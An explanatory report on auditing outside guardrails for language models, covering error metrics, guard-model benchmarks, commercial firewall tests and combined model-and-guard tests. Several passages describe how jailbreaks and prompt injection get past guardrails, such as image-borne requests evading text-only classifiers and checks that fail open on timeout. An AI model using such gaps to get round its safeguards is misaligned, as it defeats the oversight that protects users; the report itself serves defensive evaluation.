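# Independent auditing of third-party AI guardrails when the underlying model changes

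## What an outside guardrail is and what an audit of one must show

A guardrail is a control outside a language model's own training that checks, blocks or changes what users send to the model, what the model writes back, or what it does with other software. Companies that build AI products often use an outside guardrail, meaning one supplied by another organisation, which may sell it as a service or give it away as a free download. The supplier is the vendor, the company that builds the guardrail into its product is the developer, and the language model that the guardrail protects is the underlying model, which very often comes from a third company.

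These companies change their parts on different schedules. A developer may switch to a newer or cheaper underlying model and leave the guardrail as it was. Earlier tests of the guardrail used the old model, so somebody has to decide whether the results still apply to the new one. Applying a result from one model to another is a transfer of evidence, and the main problem in auditing outside guardrails is determining whether such transfers are sound.

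### One request through a product

An online shop might have an assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived and asks for the money back. An input check first scans the message for forbidden kinds of content. It can block the message, so the underlying model never receives it, or flag it, which usually means recording it and letting it through. If the message gets through, the underlying model starts on a reply.

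To reply, the model needs the order record, so it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. Another check can inspect the call before the order database runs it. The record that the database returns may also need checking, because outside text can carry hidden instructions for the model (an attack called prompt injection). The model may then call the refund tool, which moves money and is harder to undo than a rude reply. Finally, the model writes its answer, and an output check inspects it before it reaches the customer.

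Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, lets guardrails run at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The tool call and tool response checks apply only to agents, meaning models that act through tools, and are still in preview. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also lists an agent's stored memory among the inputs that need checking. It finds that output checks are slower and more expensive than input checks because they depend on the model's text and have more text to process.

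An outside vendor does not always get all of these positions. In Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product for building agents, a customer can connect an outside security service that receives every proposed tool call and returns "allow" or "block". If the service does not respond within one second, the call goes ahead by default. Pangea, a company that sells such a service, acknowledges that the user's prompt reaches the model before the service receives anything, that the service does not scan what the tool returns, and that it can only allow or block a call, not edit it. Testing Pangea's detector on stored prompts would therefore show a fair amount about the detector but little about what it can stop in Copilot Studio.

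AI Gateway, a relay that the network company Cloudflare runs between applications and the companies whose models they use, is a clearer example of one guardrail in front of many models. *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Cloudflare's announcement by Liao, describes a user asking OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini how to steal company data without getting caught. The gateway sends the prompt to Llama Guard 3 8B, a classifier that Meta trained and Cloudflare hosts. The classifier returns the category "Non-Violent Crimes", which the developer has set to "block", so the gateway refuses the request and OpenAI never receives it. If the prompt had passed, the same classifier would have checked the model's answer before the gateway returned it.

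The gateway runs the same checks for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026), since May 2026 developers have been able to reach OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cloudflare-hosted models through a single interface that applies the guardrails automatically. Replacing the underlying model can be as simple as editing its name in the request.

Liao calls this a "uniform moderation layer", but the protection varies even though the classifier is always the same. Cloudflare's *Supported model types* explains that when the gateway cannot tell what type of model it is dealing with, it checks the prompt but not the answer. Many products stream their answers, showing words as the model produces them. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, on one interface the gateway holds a streamed answer back until it has checked all of it, while on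 the other it checks the answer and logs the verdict, but the user gets the full text regardless. If the classifier does not respond, a category set to "block" stops the request, while a category set to "flag" lets it continue unchecked.

### Kinds of guardrail

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) survey guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Their paper, *SoK*, classifies guardrails by where they act and how they decide. How a guardrail decides matters more to an auditor because it determines what there is to test.

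Rule-based filters match text against fixed patterns or compare a simple measurement with a limit. One such measurement is perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a string of text is according to a language model. A perplexity limit can catch the unreadable strings that some automated attacks add to a prompt, but Wang and colleagues note that it works only against attacks of that type. Rules take little computation, and an auditor can read them.

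Fine-tuned guard models are language models that a vendor has trained further on labelled examples to return a verdict instead of holding a conversation. Meta introduced *Llama Guard* in 2023; Google has ShieldGemma, IBM has Granite Guardian and Alibaba has Qwen3Guard. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team trained its model on more than 1.19 million samples to label content as safe, unsafe or "controversial", the last for content on which reasonable policies differ. Most of these models came out of content moderation and are less suited to checking actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that wipes a disk depends on the surrounding text, not on the fact that the command is irreversible.

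Some guards, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, take a written policy at the moment of use, so a developer can change the rules without retraining anything. Granite Guardian accepts criteria in the user's own words alongside its built-in ones, though IBM warns that such criteria "require testing", and Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* still carries that warning for the newer version. An ordinary language model can also serve as a guard. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses a general-purpose Qwen model to compare each answer with lists of what a particular agent may and may not do. An auditor of any of these guards has to test the policy text too, because good results under one policy are weak evidence about another, even when the guard model has not changed.

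Probes are small classifiers that read the underlying model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of the text itself.

### Counting errors

A guardrail can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Researchers often report recall, the share of harmful items the guardrail catches, which equals one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

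F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, and is high only when both are high. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to guardrails that score an item before giving a verdict. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.871 on its guardrail benchmarks. AUROC is useful for comparing guardrails, but a developer has to pick one threshold on the score, and AUROC does not measure how many errors the guardrail makes at that threshold.

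Suppose a product receives one million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and its guardrail has 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. Of the 1,000 harmful requests, the guardrail catches 900 and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 9,990. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags, about 8%, are therefore correct.

The same guardrail looks far better on a test set in which half the items are harmful:

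| Measure | Live traffic, 1 in 1,000 harmful | Test set, half harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 98.9% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

The columns differ only in the base rate, the share of harmful items in the mix. AUROC does not change with the base rate either, so it is a poor guide to how many flags will be false. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to detecting fraud that uses faked video and voices. If 90% of attacks are prevented, the false alarm rate is 1%, and one interaction in a hundred is an attack, precision is 47.6%. If attacks are ten times rarer, precision drops to the 8% above.

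A guardrail with low precision can still be useful. If the harm is grave enough, a developer may accept sending 9,990 innocent requests to a second check in order to catch 900 dangerous ones, but may not accept refusing those 9,990 requests outright. In either case, the developer needs separate figures for the miss rate and the false alarm rate, along with an estimate of the base rate in its own product. None of these can be worked out from an F1 score alone.

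Even the two error rates depend on which items are in the test. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guard models on 79,331 texts, of which 54.7% were unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest recall, 83.97%, but their counts also imply that it flagged about 46% of the harmless texts. That false alarm rate would be unacceptable for a shop, but it is probably much higher than the rate for customers asking about parcels. Every harmless text came from a collection labelled by toxicity score, and about four in five scored between 0.3 and 0.5, just under the cut-off for "unsafe". The result is still useful as a false alarm rate on borderline texts.

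The share of live requests that a guardrail blocks is not an error rate, because the logs do not record which blocks were right or which passed requests were harmful. Someone has to label a sample. In the example above, 989,110 requests pass and 100 of them are harmful, or about one in 9,900. A reviewer who reads 1,000 passed requests at random will most likely find no misses and may wrongly conclude that there are none. To measure a miss rate on live traffic, auditors need very large samples, a way to sample more heavily where misses are likely, or their own harmful test items to send through the product.

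### Four claims that an audit may support

A developer that tells its customers an audited guardrail protects its product may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

It may mean that the guardrail detects what it should. The evidence for this is a component test, which runs the guardrail alone on stored texts with known labels and produces a pair of error rates for a stated policy. The test cannot certify that a guardrail is perfect. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model able to produce any finite string, a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, however precisely they are written. The proof does not establish how often real guardrails err, so measuring their error rates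 is still useful.

The developer may mean that the guardrail lowers harm in this product, which is a stronger claim. Wang and colleagues separate the share of attacks that get past the guardrail from the share that succeed against the whole system, because an attack succeeds only if the guardrail lets it pass and the underlying model then produces something harmful. If 20 attacks in 100 get past a guardrail and the underlying model refuses 15 of them, five succeed. If the model is replaced with one that refuses only two of the 20, 18 succeed, although the guardrail's miss rate on those prompts is unchanged. To measure this, an auditor needs a system test, which runs the guardrail and the underlying model together as users meet them, ideally once with the guardrail on and once with it off. Detection must also lead to action in time to prevent harm. Ho and colleagues insist that a correct warning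 after the victim has paid prevents nothing, and similarly, a gateway that only logs a harmful answer doesn't stop the user from reading it.

A third possible meaning is that the guardrail now running is the one the auditor tested. This can stop being true without anyone intending it. Cloudflare reserves the right to update the model behind its Guardrails feature. According to Cloudflare's *Set up Guardrails*, a developer who updates a gateway's settings programmatically and leaves out the guardrails entry switches the guardrails off and deletes their configuration. In Microsoft's Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent fully overrides the one on its underlying model, so strict settings on the model don't protect the agent's users if the agent's own settings are loose. The ordinary evidence is version records and settings files. Attestation, a statement signed by hardware that a given program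 ran, is stronger evidence.

Finally, the developer may mean that someone is responsible for the guardrail. In the gateway example, Meta trained the classifier, Cloudflare hosts it, OpenAI trained the underlying model, and the developer chose which categories to block. If a harmful answer reaches a user, each of the four can blame a part that another controls. The evidence for this claim is contracts and procedures that state who receives the alerts, who must retest after a change, and who has the authority to take the product offline.

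One of these claims can be false even when the evidence for another is excellent. For example, a guardrail with a 2% miss rate does nothing on a gateway where someone has switched it off.

### What makes an examination an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. It distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The paper's proposal covers companies that train the most capable models, not those that only build on them. Its definition of an audit still fits an outside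 guardrail if the auditor is independent of both the vendor and the developer.

A benchmark is much narrower than an audit. It is a fixed collection of labelled items and a way of scoring them, and it can at most support the claim about detection. The scoring rules alone can change the result. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen's "controversial" label as unsafe, which gave the model 83.97% recall and ranked it first of 14. If they had counted the label as safe, recall would have been 46.75% and the model would have ranked tenth. An auditor would have to find out which of the two settings the developer runs.

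In a red-team exercise, people or programs search for inputs that defeat the protection. A success proves that a weakness exists, which no average score can do, but it does not show how common such failures are in ordinary use. An unsuccessful search may mean only that the searchers had too little time or skill.

Vendors also publish test results, which are often detailed and honest, but they choose the tests and how to summarize them. The Qwen team report an average F1 of 90.0 for their largest guard on seven English prompt benchmarks, ahead of every rival in the table. The guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The average uses the better mode's score on each benchmark, as the caption discloses. A developer, however, has to choose a mode before knowing what users will send. Over the same seven benchmarks, each mode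 alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing model, PolyGuard. A buyer who read only the reported average would therefore expect better performance than either mode delivers.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For an outside guardrail, the identity of the underlying model is the obvious candidate for such a condition, but opinions differ on whether it should be one. On one view, auditors can test the guardrail as a separate part, and the result stays valid for any product that uses it in the same way. On another, the result belongs to a particular pairing of guardrail and underlying model, so a new model calls for a new system test. The third view makes the developer the main subject of the audit, because the developer chooses the guardrail, configures it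 and decides whether to test again when the model changes.

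## The case for testing the guardrail as a separate part

The case for component tests starts from the fact that changing the underlying model doesn't change a guard model's verdict on a given text, as long as the guard's weights, policy and threshold stay the same and it runs without random sampling.

For a fixed set of prompts, testing an input check that is set to block shows the maximum number of attacks that can succeed, even after the developer changes the model. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 attack prompts got past the guardrail, and either five or 18 of them succeeded, depending on the underlying model. If the guardrail is such a check, no more than 20 can succeed with any model, because an attack has to pass the check first. False alarms carry over too. If the check blocks a harmless question about a parcel, the customer gets no answer from either model.

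Component tests are also much cheaper. Testing 14 guards on one collection of texts takes 14 runs. Testing each guard with ten underlying models takes 140, and every new model adds another 14. A small company that downloads a free guard is unlikely to pay for that, but it and the guard's other users can read a public result. Because all the guards are tested on the same texts, buyers can also compare products, which is hard when each vendor designs its own test.

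A test of the whole system can hide a bad guardrail. If the underlying model refuses nearly every harmful request on its own, the product will look safe even when the guardrail catches nothing, and the developer may not find out until it switches to a more compliant model. Testing the guardrail separately would expose the weakness before the switch.

### How a component test is built

The comparison of 14 guard models by Harsh and colleagues is a good example because they document most of the choices such a test involves.

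The 79,331 texts came from four public collections. RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of ordinary sentences with toxicity scores, supplied 67,521. BeaverTails, which human annotators labelled, supplied 11,553. The remaining 257 came from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of harmful requests written to test whether language models refuse them. The team kept only texts that fitted eight categories: violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, self-harm, profanity, threats and health misinformation. This excluded requests about cybercrime, financial crime and breaches of privacy, so an online shop that worries mainly about fraud would learn little from the results.

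To label the texts, the team counted everything from HarmBench and StrongREJECT as unsafe and kept the human labels in BeaverTails. For RealToxicityPrompts, they used scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity rater, and labeled a text unsafe if it scored above 0.5 on any of seven scales. The labels for 85% of the benchmark therefore come from another classifier. Each of these scores also averages the toxicity of a prompt and its continuation. Since the team tested the guards only on prompts, they may have marked some guards wrong because of words the guards were never given.

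The scores depend heavily on the choice of 0.5 as the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of the texts would count as unsafe, and with 0.7 only 24.4% would. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increases Qwen's recall from 71% to 92% and reduces its precision from 97% to 34%, even though its verdicts stay the same. Harsh and colleagues defend 0.5 partly by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own figures the five leading guards all peak at 0.4. The ranking is more stable than the scores, since the same three guards have the highest recall at every cut-off they tried.

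The guards also use different categories. ShieldGemma has four harm categories and Nemotron, a guard from Nvidia, has 23, so the testers have to convert every guard's answers to "safe" or "unsafe". DuoGuard returns a probability for each of 12 risks, and the testers counted a text as flagged if any probability passed 0.5. PoliteGuard, an Intel model that rates politeness, has four labels, and the testers counted only "impolite" as unsafe. It would presumably miss a polite threat, but Intel did not build it to catch threats. Llama Guard caught only 12% of the profanity, which is not among the 14 hazards Meta trained it to recognise. Some of the misses in a test like this are disagreements about policy, so a buyer has to check whether the testers' policy resembles its own.

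Finally, the team chose to rank the guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. That may be right for some products, but a guard that flagged every text would rank first.

### What the 14-guard comparison found

The table gives each guard's recall and the false alarm rate calculated from the published recall and precision. The last two columns give recall on the web sentences and on StrongREJECT's 154 harmful requests.

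| Guard | Parameters | Recall, all texts | False alarm rate | Recall, web sentences | Recall, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4B | 84% | 46% | 80% | 55% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8B | 77% | 31% | 73% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 74% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| MD-Judge | 7B | 71% | 31% | 62% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian | 8B | 69% | 25% | 62% | 100% |
| DynaGuard | 8B | 67% | 24% | 59% | 100% |
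| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 64% | 24% | 56% | 82% |
| EthicalEye | 0.27B | 60% | 36% | 71% | 23% |
| PoliteGuard | 0.11B | 59% | 54% | 61% | 30% |
| GuardReasoner | 3B | 51% | 22% | 40% | 99% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45% | 12% | 38% | 89% |
| Llama Guard | 12B | 33% | 11% | 22% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20B | 25% | 7% | 20% | 83% |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.11B | 16% | 10% | 18% | 8% |

Guardrails with high recall mostly also have high false alarm rates. Qwen and Llama Guard therefore differ partly in how readily they flag borderline texts, which a developer can sometimes change with a setting. PoliteGuard, however, flags 59% of the unsafe texts and 54% of the safe ones, which is little better than chance.

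The overall ranking also depends heavily on the mix of texts. Web sentences make up 73% of the unsafe items, and the two sets of harmful requests less than 1%. Qwen comes first overall but 11th on StrongREJECT, where it misses 70 of 154 requests and five other guards miss none. Llama Guard and GPT-OSS Safeguard, both near the bottom overall, do far better than Qwen there. EthicalEye drops from third on the web sentences to 13th on BeaverTails. Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as consistent across sources, but that holds only loosely, and mainly for the guards built on larger language models. The overall ranking is close to useless for judging how well guards catch harmful requests, which probably matter more than rude web sentences to a company choosing a guard for a chat assistant.

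The team reports that bigger guards are not better. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of a guard's size is 0.21 (p = 0.48), so a correlation at least this strong would turn up about half the time if size made no difference. The team calls the relationship "inverse" in one place, although the coefficient is slightly positive. With only 14 guards, which also differ in their makers, training data and policies, the result can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. At least one size is also uncertain, since the paper lists DynaGuard at 8 billion parameters in its results and 4 billion in its implementation notes.

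### GuardBench

Comparing large and small versions of the same guard removes some of these differences. GuardBench, an older benchmark that Elias Bassani and Ignacio Sanchez presented in 2024, makes this comparison possible. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, it came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has 40 datasets, five of them new, and was the first independent benchmark for guard models. Independent here means the testers did not sell any of the guards they tested.

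In October 2025 its public leaderboard listed 15 models. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 was first with an average F1 of 86.38, followed by three more Granite models. The best guard from another company was one of Nvidia's, at 82.20. The leaderboard has five pairs of larger and smaller versions of the same release, and the larger version scores higher in four of them. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, scores 78.27 with 8 billion parameters and 70.78 with one billion. The exception is ShieldGemma, whose 9-billion version scores slightly lower than its 2-billion one. Size therefore seems to help within a family, but a buyer cannot rely on it when choosing between families.

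The average has six parts: English prompts, English answers, and prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. Each part counts equally, so the four other languages make up two-thirds of the score. MD-Judge is 11th on the leaderboard because its F1 drops from 86 on English prompts to between 66 and 72 in the other languages. It would be fifth on the two English parts alone. Granite Guardian's F1 drops much less, even though IBM trained it on English data only.

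IBM Research used the leaderboard to promote its models. This was reasonable because the GuardBench paper came out before IBM released them, so someone else had chosen the test. But IBM's article reports the F1 scores as percentages, and a reader could easily take 86% to be the share of texts that the guard classified correctly. The leaderboard gives only F1, without the two error rates behind it. It has sections for detailed results and instructions for reproducing the scores, but in October 2025 both still read "coming soon".

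GuardBench was also out of date. It did not include Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in 2025, or Granite Guardian 3.3, the version that Harsh's team tested. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 78 on GuardBench, while Llama Guard 4 has 47 in the 14-guard comparison. These scores don't show that Meta's newer guard is worse, because the two tests use different texts, labels and policies. Products can be compared only on the same component test. Public test items can also end up in a vendor's training data, so a good score on them may not hold on new inputs.

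### Commercial test laboratories

GuardBench and the 14-guard comparison both cover models that anyone can download. Many companies instead buy a finished product, often called an AI firewall, that combines classifiers with fixed rules, traffic limits and a management console. In 2026, two laboratories that test security products set out to test these firewalls.

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) has 32 scenarios. Eight test what users send, 13 test what the model sends back, and three test the documents that a product retrieves to help the model answer. The other eight test for false alarms and are well chosen. They include a security training text that discusses prompt injection, an order number that looks like a password, and a 16-digit number that isn't a payment card. The laboratory runs every test several times and sets up each product with the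 vendor's recommended defaults, so the results will apply best to customers who keep those defaults.

A product gets full marks for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% for one that it blocks without logging, and 25% for one that it logs but lets through. Logging counts because the laboratory believes a security team has to be able to investigate an attack afterwards. Before any weighting, a product that blocks every attack but logs none scores 75%, the same as one that blocks and logs three attacks in four and neither blocks nor logs the fourth. Readers would need separate counts of blocked and logged attacks to tell these two products apart.

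SecureIQLab filed its plan with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose standard requires a laboratory to announce a test in advance, disclose how it was funded and treat all products equally. Vendors see their results first and have two weeks to dispute them. The plan names 18 products under consideration, including Cloudflare's Firewall for AI, Google's Model Armor and Check Point's Lakera. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) promised results in time for Black Hat, a summer security conference, and AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 20 July 2026 as the publication date. As of early December 2026, no results appear to be public.

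The closest match is a different SecureIQLab test, which covered 12 firewalls that protect websites and their APIs. SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* reports that nine of the 12 scored 100% for stopping prompt injection, while the lowest scored 35%. The test included only 35 harmless items for language models. A perfect score on those items is weak evidence, because a product that flagged none of them could still have a false alarm rate of about 8%.

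On 28 April 2026, NSS Labs announced its own method for testing what it calls AI Protection Systems, which it defines as products that work outside the underlying model, application or agent. The company describes eight areas of testing, including prompt injection, data theft, misuse of tools and speed, with hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Vendors cannot see all the test cases beforehand, which makes it harder to tune a product to the test. The eighth area, "cross-model integration", was not on the list of seven that the company published in March. It is directly relevant when a developer changes the model, but NSS Labs does not explain in the announcement whether the term means that a product can connect to several models or that it protects them equally well.

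NSS Labs also deliberately gives up some comparability. It tests each product against the features its vendor has documented and does not intend to name a winner. This is fair to specialised products, but two scores may cover different sets of features. No results from this programme appear to be public either. NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026), on a test of ordinary network security, suggests what they might look like. It names the exact version and configuration of the product and reports 15 wrong blocks among 4,098 legitimate items. It also reports 311 of 317 exploits blocked and gives the rate as 99.05%, but the correct figure is 98.1%. Readers can find this small error only because the release includes the counts.

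Who funds these tests also matters. SecureIQLab says it is paying for its own test, while NSS Labs published a white paper on guardrail testing with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft (Knowles, 2026, *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*).

The laboratories' tests do not fully isolate the guardrail. SecureIQLab places each product in front of a working application that uses a real language model, which it does not name. The output scenarios test the guardrail only if that model produces something harmful. The scoring has four outcomes, and none covers an attack that the guardrail missed but the model refused. The same firewall might therefore score differently with another model behind it. Sending every product the same stored answers, as GuardBench does for guard models, would solve this.

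### Auditing claims and lists

An auditor can also examine a separate part without producing a score. FIOR, a British company, sells a gateway that checks the identity and permissions of AI agents and blocks actions they are not allowed to take. In November 2026 the security firm NCC Group finished assessing it using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, the assessors considered 72 claims about how FIOR designs, builds, delivers and maintains the product. They examined the evidence FIOR supplied and graded each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. None was unmet. One was in doubt because FIOR had not shown that people with disabilities could install and use the gateway securely.

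Such an audit can check things that no collection of texts can, such as whether a vendor handles vulnerability reports properly. But it assesses whether the gateway can protect itself from attack. It does not establish that the gateway stops harmful actions by agents, so a buyer who reads "72 claims, none unmet" as a detection result has misunderstood it. The assessment applies only to version 26.2, and FIOR needs a new one for later releases. A change of underlying model does not affect the assessment's validity, which is how audits should work under the component view.

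An older outside control, the hash list kept by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), shows how complete an audit of a separate part can be. The list contains hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known child sexual abuse images and videos. Technology companies can compare files on their services with the list, then remove and report any matches. A wrong entry could cause problems at every company that uses the list, so one audit benefits all of them.

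NCMEC hired Concentrix, a company with long experience in content moderation, after a competitive selection. Concentrix (2024) had each of the 538,922 images and videos behind the hashes reviewed twice, independently, against the definition in US federal law. Its moderators confirmed 99.99% of them and found 59 exceptions. Of these, 55 fell outside the definition, including five drawings or animations. Two files were damaged, and in two others the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days. NCMEC's *Helping child survivors fight to remove sex abuse images* explains that the moderators used NCMEC's review system but made their judgements without its direction.

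This check covered every entry, which hardly any audit of a classifier could do, because nobody can list all the texts a classifier might receive. But the moderators worked very fast. Nine of them made more than a million reviews in eight weeks, spending between 40% and 65% of their working time on the task. With a 40-hour week, that comes to one review every four to six seconds, including the videos. Two independent reviews offer some protection against haste, but Concentrix does not report how often its two reviewers disagreed.

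Concentrix could check only whether the entries belonged on the list. It could not count the abuse images missing from the list, and the Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* points out that hash matching cannot find material that nobody has hashed before. In classifier terms, Concentrix measured something close to precision but did not measure recall. The audit also did not examine how companies install the list, which files they scan or what they do after a match.

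### What a component test leaves unmeasured

Component tests of text classifiers do measure recall. They can show that a guardrail detects what its policy describes, on texts like those in the test, but they don't measure how much harm the guardrail prevents in a given product.

The ceiling of 20 successful prompts applies only to the 100 prompts in the test. Users of a new model may write different prompts, and attackers certainly will if the old ones stop working. The ceiling is even weaker for output checks, because the underlying model writes the text that the guardrail reads. The 14-guard comparison included no answers. GuardBench includes more than 33,000 stored conversations with answers from AI models, but a guard will return the same verdicts on them after the underlying model changes. If the new model phrases its harmful answers differently, those verdicts may be a poor guide to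 how the guard handles the answers that customers now receive.

Even on a fixed set of prompts, the guard with the better score can be the worse choice. Suppose that, without a guard, the underlying model complies with 25 of 100 harmful prompts and refuses the rest. Guard A misses 20 of the 100 and guard B misses 30. If the 25 prompts the model complies with include 15 of A's misses but only five of B's, 15 attacks succeed with A and five with B. A component test would rank A first, and the developer would have to test both guards with the model to discover that B protects the product better.

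## The case for testing the guardrail together with each model

The case for system tests starts from situations like the last example, where guard B protects the product better than guard A although it misses more prompts. Users see only what the whole product produces, and a block improves that only if the model would otherwise have written something harmful. If the model would have refused anyway, the block replaces one refusal with another.

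Models differ in which requests they would answer harmfully. A guardrail that stops 80 of 100 attacks may prevent 80 harmful answers from a very compliant model but only two from a model that refuses nearly everything. A component test would give the same result in both cases. The effect of false alarms also depends on the model, since blocking a harmless question makes little difference to the customer if the model would have refused it too. On this view, a guardrail's effectiveness is specific to each model it protects.

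### The four-arm test

To measure a guardrail's contribution, an auditor can run the same requests through four versions of the product: the model alone, the model with an input check, the model with an output check, and the model with both. Each version, or arm, gets a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Arm | Harmful requests answered, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
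|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25 | 2 |
| With input check | 10 | 5 |
| With output check | 8 | 3 |
| With both | 4 | 6 |

The input check prevents 15 harmful answers (25 minus 10) and the output check prevents 17. Together they prevent 21, not 32, because either check alone would have stopped 11 of them. A developer that already has the input check would therefore prevent six more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests by adding the output check, but would also refuse one more of every 100 harmless requests. Without the first arm, an auditor could not attribute any of these differences to the guardrail.

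An auditor doesn't always need a separate run for each of the four arms. If the checks only block text and never rewrite it, the auditor can store one answer per request, run both checks on everything, and work out what each arm would have delivered. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, did this with 970 prompts and a small Qwen model. Their guardrail, Jev, returns a probability that a text is harmful. They compared the model alone with two guarded setups, one using an input check and the other a tiered design. The tiered design blocks prompts that score very high, passes those that score low, and checks the model's answer for those in between.

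The model alone answered 73.2% of the 720 harmful prompts. Adding the input check cut this to 2.4% but raised refusals of 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, from 1.2% to 10.8%. The tiered design answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones. The output check contributed little, stopping seven answers to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones.

By Cognetti and Krishnamachari's counts, the input check blocked 698 harmful prompts, but the model would have refused 188 of these anyway, so 510 blocks changed the outcome. With a model that refused more of these prompts, fewer of the blocks would have changed the outcome. The 73.2% figure somewhat overstates harm because they counted any answer that was not a refusal. When one of the team read 40 of these answers, six were safe.

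Counting refusals without also testing the model alone can greatly overstate a guardrail's effect. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put a text classifier, WildGuard, in front of two open models and sent 100 disguised harmful requests in each setting. The classifier blocked 28 to 30 of them and the models refused another 34 to 44, so crediting the guardrail with every refusal would more than double its count. Attack success was only 9 to 20 points lower than for the unguarded models, so many of the attacks it blocked must have been ones that would have failed anyway.

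The guardrail's share of the refusals rose to 99% when the testers let it read the plain request behind the disguise, which no guardrail in a real product could do. Its share dropped to zero when the request arrived as an image, because WildGuard reads only text. With one of the models and a text-only guard, the product still looked safe because 91 of 100 responses to the image requests were refusals, but all of those refusals came from the model. The other model, Pixtral, answered many of the same requests, and attacks succeeded about 60% of the time with or without a text-only guard. A developer that tested only with the first model could have switched to Pixtral believing that the guardrail worked on images.

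### What the jailbreak-guardrail comparison measures

The survey by Wang and colleagues also includes an experiment, with nine kinds of attack against two underlying models, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. They score each guardrail on five measures:

- Attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past the guardrail and also draw a harmful answer. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.
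- Pass-guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail fails to stop. For an input check, this is the miss rate on attack prompts.
- Extra delay is the average response time with the guardrail minus the time without it.
- Memory overhead is the increase in peak memory use on the graphics processor.
- False positive rate is the false alarm rate, measured on two sets of harmless requests.

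The team then rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the five into an overall score, using the attack results for Llama 3 only. The table gives some of the 13 entries.

| Guardrail | Attack success, Llama 3 | Attack success, Vicuna | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% | – |
| Prompt Guard (input) | 16.3% | 34.3% | 1 |
| Llama Guard (output) | 22.5% | 50.3% | 2 |
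| WildGuard (input) | 14.3% | 18.5% | 6 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 53.7% | 12 |
| GuardReasoner (input) | 13.5% | 15.6% | 13 |

GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before giving a verdict, lets the fewest attacks succeed with either model. It still ranks last overall because it is slow and needs a lot of memory, and the ranking counts each of those as much as attack success. The ranking mostly shows that no guardrail is best at everything. Wang and colleagues say that the choice depends on the deployment, and a developer would do better to read the five columns than the rank.

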